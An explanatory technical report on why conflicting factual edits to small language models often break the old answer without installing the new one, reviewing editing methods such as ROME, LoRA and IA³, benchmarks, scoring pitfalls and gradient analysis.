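# Why conflicting factual edits fail in small language models: disruption without replacement

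## What is a factual edit, and when has it worked?

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. It learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stop changing when training ends, so a model that finished training before an election will still name the old president after it. A factual edit is a change to the weights meant to alter the model's answer to one factual question. The alternative is to put the correct information in every prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged but makes every query longer and depends on how well the model uses that information.

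*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for wanting an edit: information goes out of date, models pick up individual mistakes, and developers want to remove sensitive information (hazardous knowledge is the obvious case in safety work). Safety researchers also give test models false beliefs on purpose, so that the researchers know what there is to find. They often do this by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all take the new fact for granted.

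### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a score for every token v in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, ℓ(v). A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(v | x) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. The ratio of two probabilities, P(a)/P(b), equals exp(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)), so a token with a lead of 3 is about 20 times as probable as its rival, and a token with a lead of 7 is about 1,100 times as probable. In the unedited model, the old answer's lead over the new one is the prior margin. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, treat an edit as a contest over this margin: the new answer overtakes the old one when the edit shifts the difference between their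 logits by more than the prior margin. To appear in the output, of course, it also has to beat every other token.

Many answers take several tokens. The model picks one, appends it to the text and predicts the next, so the probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, …, y_T) is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

An answer's raw probability is the product of its token probabilities. Each is at most one, so a longer answer such as "Meta AI" is at a disadvantage against a shorter one such as "Google". A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens.

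Most editing experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at each step. An answer can therefore become much more probable without appearing in the output. For example, if an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.1% to 30% and lowers the old one's from 95% to 40%, the model still outputs the old answer.

### Novel facts and conflicting edits

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example of the Space Needle (s), its location (r) and Seattle (o). A prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" expresses s and r, and the model supplies o. An edit replaces o with a new object, o*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write this as (s, r, o → o*) in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language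 Models*.

In practice, as Hase and colleagues put it, editing changes a model's output for a prompt from an undesired one to a desired one. This is much less than changing a database record, though the notation makes the two look alike. An edit may not carry over even to the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from the one that places the Space Needle in Seattle.

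The triple also hides a distinction on which most of this subject turns: whether the model had an answer to begin with. With a novel fact it had none. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, used a language model to invent such facts, for instance that the mother tongue of one Sylvan Myrthil is Sylvan. Nobody of that name exists, so no earlier answer stands in the way. A conflicting edit contradicts something the model already says. Ngugi (2025), in *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, tried to make Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, name Google as the developer of the software library PyTorch, when its training data had taught it Meta AI. (That paper is also the source of the phrase "disruption without replacement", for edits that break the old answer and fail to install the new one.)

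Conflicting edits are harder to learn even when training has no length limit. Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When they fine-tuned the whole model until it learned the later facts, it needed twice as many passes through the data if those facts contradicted existing ones.

### How an edit changes the weights

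Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks consist mostly of large matrices of numbers. Editing methods differ in which of these numbers they can change and how they change them.

Full fine-tuning may change all of them. It continues ordinary training on prompts paired with the new answer. Starting from the original weights Φ₀, it follows the gradient towards weights Φ that maximise

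Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of each token of the new answer, summed over the answer and over all the training pairs. Two features of this formula matter later. It has no term for any other fact, so nothing in it protects the rest of what the model has learned. And each token's probability assumes that the earlier tokens of the answer are already correct.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix W with

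W + (α/r)BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r, A is r by k, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The rank r is small, often 8 or less. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Afterwards one can add the product into W and keep a model of the original size. Hu and colleagues showed that this saves a great deal of memory while matching full fine-tuning on language tasks, but those tasks seldom ask a model to contradict itself, so the result says little about conflicting edits.

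IA³ trains still fewer numbers. It comes from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), and it leaves every matrix alone and rescales the activations, the intermediate values that flow between them. An activation vector x becomes

l ⊙ x

where l is a learned vector of the same length and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Each layer gets three such vectors: one for the keys and one for the values in the attention block (the quantities by which tokens find and pass on information), and one for the middle of the feed-forward block. All entries start at one, which again means no change. Within a layer, IA³ can turn a unit up or down, but the unit still responds to the same input pattern. LoRA has no such restriction, since the product BA can make a unit respond to something new. Whether this makes IA³ the gentler editor or merely the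 weaker one is an empirical matter.

ROME (rank-one model editing) hardly trains the weights. Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They scrambled the subject's name inside GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that it no longer produced the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect at the subject's last token. ROME therefore treats the second matrix W of one such block as a lookup table that maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector Wk, which encodes the subject's properties.

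The edit has three steps. ROME computes a key k\* for the subject, averaging the block's activations over 50 short random prefixes placed before the name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value v\*, a vector that would make the new answer probable if the block produced it, with a penalty that keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original. Finally it computes the new matrix in closed form:

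Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and of all the matrices that do so, Ŵ changes the outputs for the other stored keys least, measured by squared error. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA update with r = 1. A successor, MEMIT, extends the idea to many facts at once. Methods in this family are called locate-then-edit.

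A newer approach, *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), also skips the per-fact training by using a hypernetwork, a second network that generates LoRA matrices from a document in a single pass. Adapters of this sort handle novel facts much better than conflicting edits. On Gemma-2B, Cheng and colleagues got 96.7% accuracy on questions about novel facts. But when they used a document in which the UK had moved its capital from London to Birmingham, the model still answered London to most phrasings of the question.

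### The standard tests

Researchers usually check an edit in three ways. They ask the trained question again (reliability, or efficacy). They rephrase it, so a model edited on "Who developed PyTorch?" is also asked "What company is behind PyTorch?" (generalisation). And they ask questions whose answers the edit should not have changed (locality, or specificity). Hase and colleagues illustrate how much these checks miss. If Beyoncé releases a new album, the model should change its answer on how many albums she has made and keep its answer on where she was born, but it is much less clear what it should say about how many songs she has written.

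The best-known benchmark for conflicting edits is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to install, paraphrases of it, and "neighbourhood" prompts. These prompts are about similar subjects for which the original answer is correct, which makes them a tougher check than random facts. For example, after an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, two of the competing methods also made the model say that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine.

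On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 100% of the trained prompts, 96.4% of the paraphrases and 75.4% of the neighbourhood prompts, compared with 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts for the unedited model. Fine-tuning a single layer also reached 100% on the trained prompts, but its neighbourhood score fell to 40.4%.

An edit passes in CounterFact if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The test ignores all other answers, so a model that gives the new answer 2%, the old answer 1% and some third answer 60% passes, though nobody who talked to it would say that the edit had worked. This hardly matters for ROME on the trained prompts, where the new answer led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on average. On paraphrases the average lead was only 62.7 points, so the 96.4% pass rate seems to overstate how well the edits worked there.

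### Teacher-forced and free answers

Many tests also score the model's answer in a way that can overstate an edit's success. Suppose an edit should make a model output that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, and that each name is one token. The edited model gives "Horacio" a probability of only 5%, but gives "Coppola" 95% after "Horacio". Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. The model gets "Horacio" wrong, but it still scores 50% because it gets "Coppola" right once the test has supplied "Horacio". When it has to generate the whole answer itself, it starts with some other name and doesn't produce "Coppola" either. The two procedures agree on one-token answers, where there are no earlier tokens to supply, and teacher forcing helps the model more as answers get longer.

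Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring had inflated the field's results. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers. Published success rates were near 96%, but with realistic scoring the average on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%.

That comparison changes four things at once. Two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, also scored low enough to pull down the average (ROME on its own scored 58.5%). A controlled study on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 of the questions, is more informative. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules.

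| Success on the edited question (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, correct earlier tokens supplied | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Free generation, cut at the right length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer, instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
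| Answer runs on to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Dropping teacher forcing lowers the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points. Letting the answer run to its natural end lowers them more, by 17 to 23 points, because edited models often produce the right answer and then continue into repetition, irrelevant remarks or a contradiction. Anyone who wants a usable model should count all of these as failures. But the bottom row also treats a model that says the right name and then repeats it the same as one that never says the name, and these cases differ if the question is only whether the new fact went in. The row for free generation cut at the right length is probably a better measure of that, though it uses information that no real user would have.

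Some recent work still reports teacher-forced accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts each token when given the correct earlier tokens. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that writes LoRA adapters for a 284-billion-parameter model, and reports 84.9% teacher-forced accuracy on unseen documents. The base model, without any document, scores only about 22 points lower. Most of the 84.9% therefore reflects the model's general ability to continue text, so it shouldn't be read as the share of facts the adapters stored.

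Yang and colleagues also applied their realistic scoring to CounterFact, making one edit at a time on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. ROME installed the false answer on the trained question in 84% to 88% of cases. These rates are high for small models under strict scoring, and they rule out any simple claim that small models cannot take conflicting edits. They are also higher than ROME's rates on QAEdit (56% to 69%), where the edits correct mistakes instead of contradicting true facts. This suggests that contradiction alone is a poor predictor of failure. It doesn't show that contradiction helps, because the two benchmarks use different questions and answers, and the CounterFact runs did not screen for facts that each model actually held beforehand.

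On paraphrased CounterFact prompts, ROME's success fell to between 42% and 49%, compared with the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues had measured on GPT-2 XL. The models and versions of ROME differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the older test counted an edit as successful if the new answer was simply more likely than the old one.

Editing methods also do poorly as edits accumulate. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in the same model, FT-M averaged 40.5% success on the edited questions, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

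## What is "disruption without replacement", and where has it been seen?

A conflicting edit can go wrong in several ways, and a low success rate does not tell them apart. Suppose someone asks an edited model many differently worded questions about one fact and sorts the replies. Let o be the share that give the old answer, n the share that give the new one, and u the share that give neither. If no reply contains both, then

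o + n + u = 1

Disruption without replacement occurs when o is high before the edit but neither o nor n is high afterwards. "High" needs a cut-off, and any choice, such as 90%, is a convention.

| Outcome | Old answer | New answer | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replacement | Rare | Reliable, even when the question is reworded | Rare |
| Resistance | Still reliable | Rare | Rare |
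| Reversion | Disappears at first, then returns | Appears at first, then goes | Rare |
| Disruption without replacement | No longer reliable | Not reliable | Often common |

A model can fit the definition in the last row without a rival answer, for example by giving the old answer half the time and the new one the other half. That model has at least partly learned the new fact, unlike one that names some third thing. A good report would therefore give o, n and u separately instead of just the label.

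Reversion is the only row that describes a sequence, so an observer can identify it only after seeing the model give the new answer. The same edit can revert on some questions and produce rival answers on others. An edit can disrupt the old answer only if the model reliably gave that answer beforehand.

The table covers only models' answers to open questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also has the model judge whether a proposed answer is correct. After continued fine-tuning on an updated fact, a model could generate the new answer and still accept both the old and the new one as correct, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" regime. In the table, this would count as successful replacement, even though the model still accepts the old answer.

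### What a yes-or-no test misses

Two edited models could each give the new answer to 10% of questions. The first gives the old answer to 88% and something else to 2%, while the second gives the old answer to 15% and something else to 75%. A test that records only whether the new answer appeared scores both models at 10%, even though the first has mostly kept the old fact and the second has lost it without gaining the new one. Someone who abandoned the edit could keep using the first model but would have to restore the second from a backup.

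The CounterFact test has the opposite fault, since it only compares the new answer with the old one and so could count the second model as a success. Disruption can therefore go unnoticed because it counts as a failure on one test and a success on another.

Counting the old answer as well removes much of the ambiguity. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) does this for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After a single update, the model still gave the outdated answer to 9.81% of CounterFact paraphrases with LoRA, 8.58% with MEMIT and 1.28% with the paper's own method. Any other errors after the LoRA update were not returns to the old answer. The paper attributes both the return of older knowledge and "ambiguous answers" to strong prior knowledge, but its retention figure counts only the first.

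### The paper that supplied the phrase

*Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, posted by Ngugi in August 2025, is the source of the PyTorch edit from Meta AI to Google. The edited model is Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The method starts with circuit localisation, a search for the internal components that encode the old fact. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. The model then goes through two rounds of IA³ training, first to stop giving the old answer and then to learn the new one, hence the name "unlearn-then-learn".

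If the unlearning stage works, the model no longer gives the old answer and has not yet learned the new one. This is the state that this report calls disruption without replacement. The second stage then has to teach the model the new answer. Disruption is a failure when the process ends in this state.

According to Ngugi's summary in *Current Work*, a web page that lists the author's publications, the finished model gave the new answer with 98.50% accuracy and had a "forget rate" of 96.00% for the old one. It scored 72.00% on control facts, which the edit should have left alone, compared with about 20% for direct fine-tuning with LoRA and about 40% for direct fine-tuning with one-stage IA³.

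The first two figures seem slightly inconsistent. If the forget rate is the share of replies without the old answer, then 4% of replies still contained it. But if 98.5% of replies gave the new answer, only 1.5% did not. Either the two figures come from different prompts, or some replies named both companies. Both explanations are harmless here because the edit plainly worked. In a less clear case, the same ambiguity would make it impossible to work out how many replies contained neither answer.

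The control score of 72% is far better than 20%, but the edited model still got more than a quarter of the control questions wrong. How many of these errors the edit caused depends on how the unedited model scores on the same questions.

Ngugi's comparison with direct fine-tuning doesn't show disruption without replacement. Scores on control facts measure collateral damage, but they don't show whether the model answered Meta AI, Google or something else when asked about PyTorch. The abstract names two problems with conflicting edits, resistance to the new fact and the forgetting of unrelated knowledge, but neither is disruption without replacement.

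The paper calls the direct approaches "previous methods", but their round baseline figures probably come from preliminary runs in the same project rather than an earlier study by the same author. Ngugi lists only one earlier preprint, from June 2025, which is about aligning Swahili and English words inside a language model and involves no factual edits. The paper names the pattern well, but readers will need other sources for measurements of it.

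Ngugi credits the improvement on control facts to circuit localisation, but the comparison behind that claim changes two things at once, since one-stage IA³ lacks both the localisation step and the unlearning stage. A run with both training stages but no localisation would separate their effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives some reason to doubt Ngugi's explanation. It found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore technique behind ROME, had located the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) is more favourable to localisation in general. It found that the robustness of edits differed starkly depending on which method had chosen the components to train, and it distinguishes methods that look for whatever preserves the model's output from methods that look for a particular mechanism, such as the lookup of a fact.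 Localisation may well have helped on Phi-3-mini, but the 72% result doesn't establish that it did.

Ngugi also tested the edited model with a few hand-written probes. The model could still reason about the old fact under a stated condition and recall it when the user explicitly confirmed it. Ngugi calls this "soft forgetting", meaning the edit suppresses the old answer by default but leaves it in the model. A few probes of one edit can show that soft forgetting happens, but not how often.

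The same limit applies to the whole paper, which concerns one fact in one model. Ngugi leaves edits of several facts to future work. A score of 98.50% requires at least 133 replies if it comes from a single run, but all of them answer questions about the same edit. They measure how well that edit holds when the questions are reworded, and provide almost no evidence about how other facts would behave.

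PyTorch is also a slightly odd test case. Google makes TensorFlow, the best-known competing library, so the new answer is false but very plausible, and an edit that named an unrelated company might have a different result. The old answer also has several forms. PyTorch came out of Facebook before the company renamed itself Meta, so a test that searched only for "Meta AI" would count "Facebook" as a competing answer and misclassify resistance as disruption. These problems don't make the result wrong, but a general claim about small models would need many facts, chosen in advance, and more than one model.

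### Edited models that settle on neither answer

Better evidence for the pattern predates the term. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested 50 false facts that MEMIT had successfully installed, one at a time, in Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 played a user who chatted with the edited model for up to five turns and approached the fact through related topics. Human annotators then read the dialogues.

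In 19 of the 50 dialogues (38%), the model gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 11 (22%), it took back the new answer and settled on neither. One edit changed the author of the novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly recalled that he is a biologist and then contradicted itself about the book.

The annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the dialogues, and in 16% the model declared something real to be fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by someone else. Ma and colleagues think that a confused model invents material to support its confusion or to avoid answering. If so, "neither answer" will often mean that the model has avoided the question, rather than settled on a single competing answer.

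Eleven dialogues out of 50 is a small count, so the 95% interval around 22% is wide, from about 13% to 35%, and the gap between 19 reversions and 11 cases of neither could easily be chance. GPT-4 was also instructed to look for confusion and induce contradictions, so the rates in ordinary chat are probably lower. As a control, the paper shows that the unedited model stood by the true answer in the *Misery* dialogue, which is reassuring but limited evidence because it is only one dialogue.

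These edits also worked at first, since the model began by giving the new answer. They show that an edited model can end up with neither answer, but not that training can leave it with neither from the start.

In a second, larger experiment in the same paper, Ma and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts, again one at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat, and let the model generate freely. They checked separately whether the new answer and the old answer appeared in the first sentence of its reply. On the trained wording, ROME and MEMIT both succeeded 99.9% of the time. The table shows the results when the prompt changed. The "neither" columns are 100 minus the other two scores, and they are minimum values because a reply that names both answers counts twice.

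| Replies containing each answer (%) | ROME: new | ROME: old | ROME: neither | MEMIT: new | MEMIT: old | MEMIT: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reworded | 74.7 | 2.2 | 23.1 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 66.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 73.4 | 5.5 | 21.1 |
| Related passage, then trained wording | 55.7 | 26.3 | 18.0 | 81.2 | 14.5 | 4.3 |
| Related passage, then fill in the blank | 24.7 | 24.8 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 15.7 | 40.4 |
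| Related passage, then a pronoun for the subject | 21.3 | 34.9 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 33.1 |
| User doubts the answer | 16.9 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 41.9 |

With simple rewording, almost none of the failures are returns to the old answer. ROME scored about 25 points lower than on the trained wording, and returns to the old answer made up only 2.2 of those points. A yes-or-no test would record only that the model failed, so a reader could wrongly assume that most of the failures were returns to the old answer.

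The old answer comes back much more often after a passage about the subject. The passages came from Wikipedia with the old answer removed, so the model was not simply copying it. The last row is harder to interpret because one of the two doubting prompts states the old answer and then includes a scripted apology from the model, which causes some of the reversion.

Ordinary fine-tuning produces the same pattern. The paper also tested FT-M, a fine-tuning method that here trained a single layer for 25 steps, on 1,000 of the facts. The new answer appeared in 100% of replies to the trained wording. After rewording, the new answer appeared in 70.5% of replies and the old one in 7.2%. When the user expressed doubt, the new answer fell to 7.1% and the old one rose to 42.7%, so at least half of the replies contained neither.

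These results don't prove that disruption is common, because a model can give neither the old answer nor the new one even before it is edited. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the old answer to only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts and the new one to 1.1%, which leaves about 67% with neither. Some of this happens because a prompt that stops mid-sentence can continue in many ways. With worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to answer briefly, the share with the old answer rose to 57.0%, but about 40% still had neither. For 16% of the facts, the old answer wasn't more probable than the new one even before the edit.

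So the "neither" columns show how often an edit fails to carry over to new wording, but not how often it destroyed an answer the model used to give. The problem is worse on zsRE, another benchmark in the study. After a ROME edit and a simulated dialogue, the model gave the new answer to 15.1% of questions and the old one to 0.8%, which leaves at least 84% with neither. But the unedited model gave the old answer to only 20.9% of the direct prompts, so much of that 84% may not be disruption. A fair test would start with facts that the unedited model gets right under every wording in the test, then count all the answers on those same wordings after the edit.

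### When later training erases an edit

An edited model may also lose the new answer when it is trained further on unrelated data. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits, mostly commonsense reasoning questions. They compared the models before and after fine-tuning in 254 configurations.

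The edits often stopped working after fine-tuning. In Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 zsRE edits made with AlphaEdit (a locate-then-edit method designed to leave other knowledge alone) had a success rate of 93.23% before fine-tuning with LoRA and 50.45% after. The study also measured the share of successful edits that later failed, which reached 25.27% on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits.

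Cheng, Youssef and colleagues looked through examples by hand and found that the old answer did not always return once the edit was gone. The table gives five of their examples. In the first three, fine-tuning erased a successful edit, and in the last two the edit failed from the start.

| Fact | Before the edit | Intended answer | After the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
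| Origin of the show *Savdhaan India* | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Group that the Ramalinaceae belong to | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |
| Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue | French | English | United States | English |
| Gemma Bosini's voice type | singer | soprano | Au-natural | Au-natural |

Only *Savdhaan India* is a clean reversion. The first case is the clearest disruption because the model had one answer, learned a new one, and ended with a third that nobody had taught it. For the Ramalinaceae, it just repeated the name from the question.

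Cheng, Youssef and colleagues suggest that a model that loses an edit often falls back on a more frequent word of the same kind. That would fit the model answering London instead of Philadelphia. It explains less well why the model also answered London instead of Paris, which is a common word and was its own earlier answer. The examples are few and hand-picked, with no count of how often each pattern occurred, so frequency is a plausible guess for now.

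The Darrieux case is the most direct example, because immediately after the edit the model gave neither the original answer nor the intended one. It answered "United States", which isn't a language. The study explains that edits made in one batch can interfere with each other. One edit may make "English" more likely and other languages less likely, while another edit, aimed at "Russian", makes "English" less likely as a side effect. Fine-tuning then happened to remove the interference, and the intended answer appeared. The study also lists the same edit among those that succeeded at once and lasted, so the fact could be changed, and the failure depended on the conditions of the edit.

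The study's success rates can't show how common such cases are. On zsRE, an edit fails whenever the intended answer isn't the most probable one, whether the top answer is the old one or a third one. Laurent Cars is a CounterFact example, so its score depends only on whether Philadelphia is more probable than Paris. The model answered London, but that doesn't affect the score.

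## How can training weaken the old answer without installing the new one?

Ordinary fine-tuning on a new answer raises that answer's probability. For the question used in training, the old answer loses about as much probability as the new one gains, because probabilities must add up to one.

### What one training step does

Take a new answer n that is a single token. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log probability of that answer:

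L = −log P(n | x) = −ℓ(n) + log Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u))

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some token v. The first term gives −1 if v is the new answer and zero otherwise. The second gives exp(ℓ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u)), which is P(v | x). Therefore

∂L/∂ℓ(n) = P(n | x) − 1

∂L/∂ℓ(v) = P(v | x) for every other token v

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. If the old answer has a probability of 90%, the new one 0.1% and the strongest rival 5%, a step of size η raises the new answer's logit by 0.999η, lowers the old one's by 0.9η and lowers the rival's by only 0.05η. The new and old answers' logits change by far the most, both in the intended direction.

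The rival gains probability at first because training pushes the old answer down much more. With η = 1, the old answer falls to 79%, the rival rises to 10% and the new answer reaches 0.6%. But with small steps the rival never overtakes the old answer. Training pushes each unwanted answer down in proportion to its probability, so as the two probabilities converge, the pushes become equal and the gap shrinks without changing sign. The model's top answer therefore changes directly from the old one to the new one.

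This is exact only if training changes only the model's last matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits. Training the layers before it can also make a third answer more likely. Even then, a small enough step cannot make the new answer less likely on the trained question, because the loss measures that probability. Disruption without replacement must therefore have some further cause.

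This makes Ngugi's baselines puzzling. On the PyTorch question, the models fine-tuned directly with LoRA or one-stage IA³ answered Google 0% of the time and had a 100% forget rate for Meta AI. Unless the test missed replies that said "Facebook", the models completely stopped giving the old answer without learning to give the new one. This happened even though Ngugi trained and tested them on the same set of about 20 phrasings.

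Small steps that reduce the loss shouldn't cause this. General damage to the model seems the most likely explanation, since these two models also got most of the control questions wrong. Too high a learning rate could cause such damage. The percentages don't include what the models answered instead, so this is a guess.

### When neither answer wins

Most of the evidence for disruption comes from reworded questions, which training affects only indirectly. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a framework for this indirect effect. For one small step on question x, the change on another question x′ is approximately

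Δ log P(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, n)

G is the gradient derived above. K measures how much the logits for the two questions depend on the same weights, so it is near zero when the model handles the questions separately. A converts changes in logits into changes in log probability.

If training changes only the last matrix, K amounts to a single number, so the reworded question gets the same changes in token scores as the trained one, scaled up or down. If training changes the full model, K is a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens, so the drop in the old answer's score and the rise in the new one's can carry over to the reworded question by different amounts.

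In this example with invented numbers, the edit lowers the old answer's logit by 4 on a reworded question, raises the new answer's by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. To get the last column, we multiply the old answer's probability by exp(−4) and the new answer's by exp(2), then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one.

| Answer | Before the edit | Change in logit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
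| Old | 90.0% | −4 | 13.4% |
| New | 0.1% | +2 | 6.0% |
| Strongest rival | 5.0% | 0 | 40.7% |
| All others together | 4.9% | 0 | 39.9% |

The model now gives an answer that nobody trained it to give. The rival answer's logit hasn't changed, but it is now the highest because the old answer's logit has fallen below it.

The old answer loses first place to the rival once it falls by log(0.90/0.05), or 2.9, but the new answer has to rise by log(0.05/0.001), or 3.9, to pass the rival. If the old answer has fallen by more than 2.9 and the new one has risen by less than 3.9, the rival outranks both, even if the new answer has overtaken the old.

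Even if both effects carry over equally well, training can weaken the old answer without installing the new one, since equal shifts of 2.9 to 3.9 leave the rival on top. That range is wider if the old answer falls by more than the new one rises. But cross-entropy acting through the last matrix alone couldn't produce the −4 and +2 in the table, because the new answer's rise would equal the combined fall of all the others, and so could never be smaller than the old answer's fall.

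There are five candidate causes, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Candidate cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Suppression of the old answer carries over to new wordings better than promotion of the new one | Inference |
| Training stops too early, or the update is too small | Tested on novel facts only |
| Answers have several tokens | Tested on conflicting edits, with a small effect in ordinary models |
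| An unlearning loss names no replacement | Tested in preference training, inferred for factual edits |
| IA³ can rescale existing features but not add new ones | One successful edit counts against it |

### Does suppression carry over better than promotion?

The replies that Ma and colleagues collected fit this idea. After a simple rewording of the prompt, the new answer was often missing and the old one almost never came back. But the unedited model often left out the old answer too, so its absence after editing makes suppression look stronger than it is.

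Unlearning trains models to stop giving certain information. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, reports that the effect spreads to related content, so a model trained to forget about theft may also forget about bomb-making. But Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that suppression weakens quickly when the format of the question changes. Using facts about 200 famous people, they measured how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer. Training the model to refuse questions about these facts reduced that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple choice.

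Another method in the same study, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign lower probability to text that contains the fact. It cut the correct answer's probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and by 20% on multiple choice. One reason may be that a multiple-choice reply is a letter such as "A", which training never suppressed.

A new format is a bigger change than a new wording, and none of these methods taught the model a replacement fact. Ye and colleagues therefore show that suppressing an old answer can transfer poorly, but they don't show whether promoting a new one transfers any better.

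Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), seems to supply the missing evidence. Ren fine-tuned six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on chosen replies and tracked the probabilities of other replies. Rephrasings of the trained reply became more likely and later less likely, while ungrammatical replies became less likely throughout. Ren explains that training raises the probability of similar replies but, because probabilities must sum to one, also pushes everything else down.

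The downward force on the old answer exists only because the trained reply is taking up more of the total probability. If the new answer hasn't become more likely on a reworded question, this force can't lower the old answer's probability on that question. So the result doesn't show that suppression is broad and promotion narrow, or explain why the old answer should fall further than the new one rises.

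The thesis suggests where some rivals come from. An answer the model had learned for one training question also kept getting more likely as a reply to other training questions. When many edits share a training run, one edit's new answer could so become another edit's rival. The thesis offers this effect as a possible explanation of some hallucinations, but it was not tested on factual edits.

The idea that suppressing the old answer carries over to new wordings better than promoting the new one is still an inference. Recording the logits of the old answer, the new answer and the strongest rival on held-out wordings throughout training would be an easy way to test it.

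### Training that stops when the loss runs out

The gradient on the new answer's logit has magnitude 1 − P(n | x), so it shrinks as the new answer becomes more likely. Once the new answer reaches 99% probability on the trained question, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum. Further training then does very little to raise the new answer's probability on reworded questions where neither answer wins yet.

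An update with too few steps or too low a learning rate would usually leave the old answer to the trained question in place, which is resistance rather than disruption. Disruption is more likely when the model has learned the new answer to the trained question but has moved only partway toward it on reworded versions.

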